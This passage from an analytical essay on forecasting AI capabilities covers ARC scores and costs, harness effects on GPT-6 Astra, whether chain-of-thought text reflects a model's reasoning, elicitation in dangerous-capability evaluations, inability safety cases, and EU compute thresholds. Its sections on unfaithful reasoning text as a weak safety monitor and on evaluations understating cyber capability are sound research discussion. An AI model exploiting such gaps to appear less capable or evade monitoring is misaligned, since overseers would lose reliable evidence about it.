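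The leading models now score 98.5% on the first version of ARC, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, so a forecast that AI would solve such puzzles has come true. That score isn't enough to confirm a forecast that AI would learn a rule from a few examples and then use it as flexibly as a person does, and the models in these studies didn't demonstrate that ability.

### What happens outside the test

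Knowing the mechanism helps most when a forecaster wants to predict behaviour that nobody has tested. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess but could not have played checkers, because its chips generated chess moves and its formula scored chess positions. Someone who knew only that it had won might have expected it to be good at other games too, since people who play chess well can usually learn another board game quickly. Hofstadter had gone further and expected a program that played chess this well to have general intelligence.

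AlphaZero played chess even better, and it needed only the rules of a game and a way to play against itself. A forecaster who knew this would have made a different prediction, that it was likely to learn other board games, and it did learn Go and the Japanese game shogi. The forecaster would have had no reason to expect it to do well at tasks without fixed rules or a clear winner.

Tests designed for people rely on the tendency for someone with one ability to have related ones. A driving test doesn't check whether the candidate can recognise a pedestrian in a Halloween costume, because anyone who passes the rest can. A machine that passes the test by a different method may lack abilities that the test doesn't check.

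Predictions of this kind are harder to make about neural networks, because nobody writes down the procedure they learn. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*. Their group trained transformers to find paths through mazes, using records of a standard search procedure called A\*. They then gave a network trained on complicated mazes a grid with no walls, which A\* solves almost immediately. The network failed, often after writing an extremely long record of its search. The procedure it had learned worked on mazes like those in its training, but evidently wasn't A\*.

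Sometimes the mechanism supports a more optimistic forecast. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra kept notes while playing unfamiliar games. Astra recorded each object's position, the rules it had inferred and the moves it planned in a compact notation it invented as it played. A system that works like this will probably cope with many other settings with fixed rules. ARC Prize points out that its games are predictable and have definite goals, unlike much of the real world, so the notes are weaker evidence of how Astra would handle a business negotiation.

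### Cost and guarantees

Two methods can produce the same result at very different prices. When ARC Prize tested the preview of o3 in December 2024, it estimated the cost at about $27 per puzzle with six attempts and $4,560 with 1,024 attempts. It had paid people about $5 per puzzle. o3's score supported forecasts that AI would match people on ARC, but at those prices no employer would have replaced a person with o3.

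Chollet expected the cost to fall quickly, and it did. Willison quotes ARC Prize's figures for GPT-5.2 Pro a year later, and ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* gives those for a model from mid-2026:

| System | Date | Score on the first version of ARC | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| o3 preview, 6 attempts | December 2024 | 75.7% | $27 |
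| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | Mid-2026 | 88.0% | $0.67 |

ARC Prize described the first year's change as a 390-fold gain in efficiency, comparing GPT-5.2 Pro with the most expensive version of o3. Compared with the version of o3 that made six attempts at each task, GPT-5.2 Pro cost a little less than half as much and scored 15 points higher.

Someone who knew how o3 produced its score could have predicted much of this. Each attempt cost about $4.50, so repeated attempts accounted for nearly all of the $4,560. A model good enough to need only one attempt would immediately have cost about as much as a person.

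The price of a method also matters when the scores differ. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 ARC competition, a small purpose-built system, scored 24% on the second version of the test at $0.20 per puzzle. A few months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77% at $0.96 per puzzle, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*. The small system was cheaper per correct answer, at about $0.83 against $1.25, but it solved only about a quarter of the puzzles, so it would be little use to someone who needed a particular one solved.

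Costs can jump again when the task gets harder. Astra's runs on the third version of ARC cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, while ARC Prize had paid people roughly $12.78 per game attempted. The cheapest run cost as much as paying people for more than 1,300 attempts, and the test has far fewer games than that.

In planning, the older method needs far fewer computing resources than an LLM and also offers guarantees. The planning programs that Corrêa and colleagues used run on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and typically solve a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. A planning program is normally sound, meaning every plan it produces is valid. Many are also complete, meaning they find a plan whenever one exists. An LLM is neither, so Corrêa and colleagues had to run every plan through a separate checker.

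The completeness guarantee holds only with unlimited time and memory, and the best planning program still failed on 126 of the 360 tasks within its 30 minutes. Soundness is easy to restore for an LLM, because a checker can reject its invalid plans. A planning program also needs someone to describe the task in a formal language first, while an LLM can work from an ordinary description. The planning program is clearly the better choice for controlling a building's lifts all day, but the LLM may be cheaper, despite the hardware, for a one-off problem that nobody has formalised.

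### Does the intermediate text show how a model reasons?

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that it is a mistake for a forecaster to read a reasoning model's chain of thought to learn how the model works. They accept that writing this intermediate text improves the model's answers, but deny that it reliably shows how the model reached them. Training usually rewards only the final answer, so the steps before it don't have to be correct.

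Their main evidence comes from the maze experiments. The records of A\* follow a strict format, so a program can check whether each step is valid. In the trained networks, the validity of the steps was only loosely related to whether the path was correct. The researchers then trained other networks with swapped records, pairing each maze with the search record of a different maze. These networks found correct paths about as often as those trained with the right records, and sometimes more often. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped records. The researchers suggest that a consistent pattern in the training data may matter more than its meaning.

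Studies of larger models have had similar results. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* mentions a study in which 30–60% of the steps in open reasoning models' chains of thought had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. The other 40–70% did have an effect, so the result is a reason to doubt some steps rather than the whole text. In another experiment, models did better on some tasks when they wrote only rows of dots before answering.

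The proofs about transformers help explain how far such results can go. A row of dots gives a network more room to calculate in parallel, but the dots can't store the intermediate results that a task like tracking the swapped balls requires. For such tasks the text has to carry information, but it doesn't have to be readable to a person. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its chains of thought, and according to Kambhampati and colleagues, retraining it to write more readable text made its answers less accurate.

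Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects much of this criticism. He told Quanta Magazine that OpenAI's model "is reasoning like a human would", and pointed out that in May 2026 it solved the famous unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Bubeck also dismissed a study by Apple researchers in which reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on harder puzzles. He attributed the collapse to a training quirk that newer models don't have, though he added that it would be interesting to revisit the results.

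The mathematical success is strong evidence of what the models can do. The model could not have retrieved the solution from its training data, because nobody had found it yet. If what Kambhampati calls "approximate retrieval" can settle a famous open problem, the term is too broad to imply a low limit on capability.

But the success doesn't show that the text describes how the model found the proof. Outsiders can't check, because OpenAI published a summary that two experts had rewritten with another model's help instead of the original chain of thought. Kambhampati didn't deny the achievement, and told Quanta Magazine, "We are in wondrous times." He and Bubeck disagree mostly about the explanation. The maze experiments used small networks that may work quite differently from OpenAI's.

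How a model produced a mathematical proof hardly matters, since a reader or a program can check the proof itself. It matters much more when nobody can check the answer. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a study in which people saw a model's answers either alone or with its intermediate text or a summary of it. Those who saw the text were more likely to accept wrong answers. A forecast that assumes doctors or managers will catch a model's mistakes by reading its reasoning is therefore too optimistic. Kambhampati and colleagues also think it unwise to rely on such text to monitor the safety of AI systems, and would prefer that a third party verify the systems' decisions.

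The same caution applies to the ConceptARC study, which relied on rules that the models stated as part of their answers, not in their chain of thought. The rules matched the model's output grid in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, but a model could still have reached an answer in another way and described a suitable rule afterwards.

### Deciding which facts to include

A fact about the mechanism belongs in a forecast if it changes the forecaster's estimate of the conditions in which the system will work, how reliable it will be, how much it will cost or when it will arrive. A forecaster can test this by writing down all four estimates without the fact and then again with it. If they stay the same, the fact shouldn't affect the forecast, though it may still interest a philosopher or an engineer.

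| Fact about the mechanism | What it changes | Include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue's formula scored only chess positions | Conditions: it can't play other games | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 seems to have relied partly on the digits in ARC puzzles | Conditions: it does worse with other labels | Yes |
| An LLM's plans come without a guarantee | Reliability: someone has to check each plan | Yes |
| The o3 preview made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle | Cost, and the date when it would fall below a person's | Yes |
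| A chain of thought may not describe how the model got its answer | Reliability, if people judge the answer by reading the text | Only if nobody can check the answer itself |
| Specialists disagree about whether o3 is an LLM | Nothing | No |

The same fact about a method can matter to one forecast and not to another. Deep Blue was less selective than a chess master about which moves to examine. That made no difference to whether it would beat Kasparov, but it was a good reason to expect the same method to fail at Go.

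Claims about mechanisms can also be wrong, and the ones that affect a forecast are the easiest to test. Disguising the words in planning problems ruined GPT-4's results but barely affected Gemini 3.1 Pro's. A forecaster who relied heavily on the retrieval explanation in 2023 should therefore have relied on it much less by 2026.

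## How can an evaluation test for a capability and not for one way of producing it?

In September 2026 ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. The lower score was accurate for a setup that discarded most of the model's reasoning between moves. A forecaster who saw only that score might have concluded that AI was still well short of people at learning new games.

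### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that OpenAI built for its models. With each new request, it sends the model's earlier hidden reasoning back to the model. When the record of a game gets too long, it replaces the older part with a summary.

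The two headline scores come from different settings for how long the model reasons. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. With its reasoning preserved, Astra did almost equally well at every setting. The standard harness also cost more at every setting, probably because the model had to work out each game repeatedly.

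OpenAI had found the same problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and cut off the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support its explanation.

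The 99.9% depended on both the model and the harness, although The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits only the harness in its headline. The harness clearly matters, but the Provider Adapter contains no rules or strategies for the games, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with similar settings. Astra also did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol with the standard harness.

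ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models under equal conditions, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter harness shows how well Astra could perform for a customer. It is also closer to the human test in one respect, since people don't forget their reasoning after every move. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

ARC Prize also tried a third harness, in which Astra could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and predicting patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of a model and its software. The result is therefore a poor comparison with the testers, but a good guide to what a business could do with Astra.

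### What a low score rules out

An evaluator needs only one setup in which a model succeeds without outside help to show that it can do a task, but showing that it can't requires an argument covering every setup a user could reasonably try. A low score alone only supports a claim about the model with the harness and budget used in the test. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, calls a capability claim that leaves out these details "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

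Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the search for a better setup. They can give the model tools such as a code interpreter, improve its instructions, let it try again, allow more inference compute or train it further on similar tasks. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed early techniques of this kind and expressed each gain as the extra training compute that would have improved the score equally. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold one. Further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues compared published results instead of running new experiments.

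A simple setup sometimes works better than a more elaborate one. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes the three best open-source entries in a competition on the same games. The winning team let a small model write its own Python code and found that hand-made tools made it play worse. The third-placed team built a system for generating and comparing possible moves, but got its best score with that system switched off. Evaluators therefore have to try several setups, including simple ones.

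### How large are the gains?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led from AISI, ran six models on five difficult tests with much larger budgets than usual. They measured budgets in tokens, counting everything the model read and wrote. The models could also submit up to 999 answers to each problem. The table gives average gains in percentage points:

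| Test | Usual budget | Larger budget | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
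| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two columns of gains overlap because repeated answers use tokens, so they can't be added together. The programming gains look small partly because evaluators already use large token budgets for programming. HealthBench's usual budget, by contrast, is tiny, but using over 600 times as many tokens still added almost nothing. The mathematics figure is based on only 12 problems and varied a lot between models.

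The gains from repeated answers are probably larger than they would be in ordinary use. McFadyen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of the answers was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. In half the runs, they also told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Someone asking an academic question usually can't get such feedback, though a programmer can often get something similar by running tests.

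Larger budgets can also change how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures cyber skills by time horizon. Here, that means the length of the tasks a model completes 80% of the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. For the best recent models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A forecaster who extended the low-budget trend would have underestimated both the current level and the rate of progress.

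AISI recommends reporting a curve of scores against token budgets instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the last score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Finding where the curve levels off can take many tokens. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points. Suppose a model solves 40% of tasks with 2.5 million tokens and gains 5 points per doubling. It would reach about 62% with 50 million tokens, and the next 5 points would require another 50 million.

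A fixed, restrictive test can still be good for comparing models, provided nobody reads the result as the most a model can do. In May 2026 AISI acknowledged that its limit of 2.5 million tokens and its simple harness understated what models could do. It kept them because without the token limit the models solved so many of the tasks that it couldn't calculate a time horizon.

### Arguing that a model is safe because it can't do something

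AI developers sometimes need to defend a negative claim before releasing a model. In an inability argument, a developer claims that a model is acceptably safe because it couldn't cause a particular harm even without safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out how such an argument could work for cyberattacks:

1. Identify the easiest ways the model could add to the danger, such as helping a non-expert find flaws in the software of a power grid.
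2. Choose test tasks that the model would have to do well on if it could provide that help.
3. Use the scores of people with different levels of skill to set a danger threshold.
4. Show that the model stays below the threshold, and that the evaluators tried hard enough to get good results from it.

How hard evaluators should try to elicit a capability depends on who might misuse the model. A test for misuse by amateurs needs less elicitation than one for misuse by professional hackers. For the most demanding cases, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to keep improving the instructions, tools and training until further work brings little benefit. Ideally, evaluators would stop only when no known technique would predictably produce a large improvement.

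That standard supports the claim that no known method works, which, like the claim about travel in 1800, applies only as of a particular date. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this. Evaluators can follow public leaderboards to learn about new techniques, but some developers and attackers keep theirs secret, and a government may have better training data than the evaluators. The template also includes the assumption, which Goemans and colleagues leave without evidence, that it covers all the important reasons a test might understate a model's ability. Their argument depends on this assumption in the same way that a forecast depends on the assumption that only one method could work.

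Developers' main protection against unknown techniques is a safety margin, a threshold set well below the dangerous level. AISI's figures show how large the margin may have to be. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can complete cyber tasks that take a person eight hours. A test with 2.5 million tokens puts the model at two hours, so it seems to be at a quarter of the dangerous level. With 50 million tokens, the same model reaches 14 hours. The larger token budget alone exceeds the margin, which was also supposed to cover techniques nobody has tried yet.

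An argument that a model lacks a capability should also have an expiry date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to show that a model was unlikely to become dangerous "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Evaluators had to allow for the tools and training a realistic attacker could use, and forecast how much better the results might get before the next round of tests. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold, it would act as if the model had passed that threshold and apply stronger safeguards.

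That policy called for a full new round of tests after either an improvement equivalent to four times as much training compute or six months of progress in elicitation. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed were worth more than a fourfold increase in training compute, so a single new one might make an old result unreliable. The six-month figure was a guess, and Anthropic said it had no good way to measure progress in elicitation.

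A released model can improve even if its developer makes no further changes. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), researchers had stronger models build harnesses for weaker ones. Across 72 runs, the harnesses produced large and reliable gains on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs and goals, though the more capable of the weaker models gained less. This suggests that next year's models could make this year's more capable. A company can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded its weights, as it could if the model ran only on its own computers. Goemans and colleagues therefore ask for more foresight before an open release.

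*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would rely on inability arguments at first but not in the long run, because models would eventually become capable enough to be dangerous. This may already have happened in cybersecurity. According to McFadyen and colleagues, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on computer networks. A developer would find it hard to argue that such a model couldn't help an attacker, and would have to rely on safeguards instead.

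### Rules about capability and rules about computation

Lawmakers also have to decide whether to describe a capability, a method, or both, and the EU AI Act describes both. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model with "high impact capabilities" poses "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties. The Commission can establish that a model has these capabilities with tests or by its own decision. But the Act also presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

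This presumption is useful because training compute is easy to measure, and developers can calculate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. For example, 10,000 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second will pass 10²⁵ operations in about 30 days. Ord also credits compute thresholds with singling out the few systems that might be dangerous and leaving most models alone.

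But training is only one way to make a model more capable. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord argues that inference compute could break this approach. He suggests a rule of thumb in which a tenfold increase in inference compute is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute. If a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ operations, well below the threshold, and a user then gives it 10,000 times the normal inference compute, the exponent becomes

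24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8

so the model performs about as well as one trained with 10²⁷ operations. The 0.7 comes from studies that suggest a range of 0.5 to 1, which would put the equivalent between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸. All of these are above the threshold. By the same rule, about 27 times the normal inference compute would be enough to reach the equivalent of 10²⁵.

Ord's main caveat is that many techniques eventually stop helping, however much computing power a user adds. The HealthBench result is a recent example. His formula is therefore more plausible for mathematics or hacking, where a model can check its work, than for medical advice.

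Adding inference compute to the threshold would be difficult because it depends on what each user does with the model, whereas training compute is fixed for each model. As Ord points out, the law would have to regulate dangerous uses as well as dangerous objects. He considers a lower threshold for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, but thinks it would make the rule more complicated and less clear.

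The threshold can also include too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for these models warned in 2025, in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ within a few years. They had written the code for about 5 to 15 companies, and suggested that the Commission consider thresholds based on capability. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold. The Act's text still set it at 10²⁵ at the end of July. Raising it would exclude more ordinary models, but would also make it easier for a smaller model that uses a lot of inference compute to stay below it.

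Ansari (2026) concludes in *Beyond Training* that compute thresholds are useful for a first selection but can't govern what happens after training. This seems right. Training compute is a reasonable way to decide which developers must test their models, as long as nobody treats a model below the threshold as incapable. The EU's code already goes further for the models it covers, requiring state-of-the-art elicitation that matches both how people will use the model and what potential misusers could do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

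A rule can also be defined entirely by what a model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one of its thresholds at models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers for no more than five times what they cost. This covers any method, and the cost condition excludes systems too expensive to matter. But Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed its thresholds, so outsiders may find this one much harder to check than a count of operations.

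### Rewriting a test question

Suppose a hospital asks evaluators, "Can a large language model write a correct nursing rota from a single prompt?" The question names one method and allows it one attempt, without saying what counts as correct. The hospital presumably cares about getting a good rota, so the evaluators could ask for that instead:

| Part | New wording |
|---|---|
| Task | Read the staff list, the rules on rest and skills, and the nurses' leave requests in ordinary emails, and produce a four-week rota for a ward of 40 |
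| Conditions | 100 wards whose rotas nobody has published; any software; no human help after the start |
| Budget | $50 and two hours per ward, including failed attempts |
| Success criterion | On at least 90 wards, the rota breaks no rules and grants at least as many leave requests as the ward manager's rota did |

The question then becomes, "By the end of 2027, will any AI system do this task under these conditions, within this budget and to this standard?" An LLM could read the emails and pass the requests to an ordinary scheduling program. Hospitals already use such programs, so the hard part may be interpreting the emails, which was not part of the original question.

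The system may make as many drafts as the budget allows, but it has to choose one rota to submit for each ward, so it gets no credit for a correct draft that it discarded. The evaluators should also check that each manager's rota follows the rules. Otherwise, a ward might have no acceptable solution, and a failure there would not be evidence about the system's ability.

If every system fails, the evaluators can also try budgets of $5 and $500. They might report, "In March 2027, none of the four setups we tried passed on more than 70 wards, and the best was still improving at $500." This gives the hospital a reason to test again, perhaps after six months or when a new technique does well on similar tasks. If the hospital also needs to know whether an LLM can manage without a scheduling program, the evaluators can test that separately and state the restriction.
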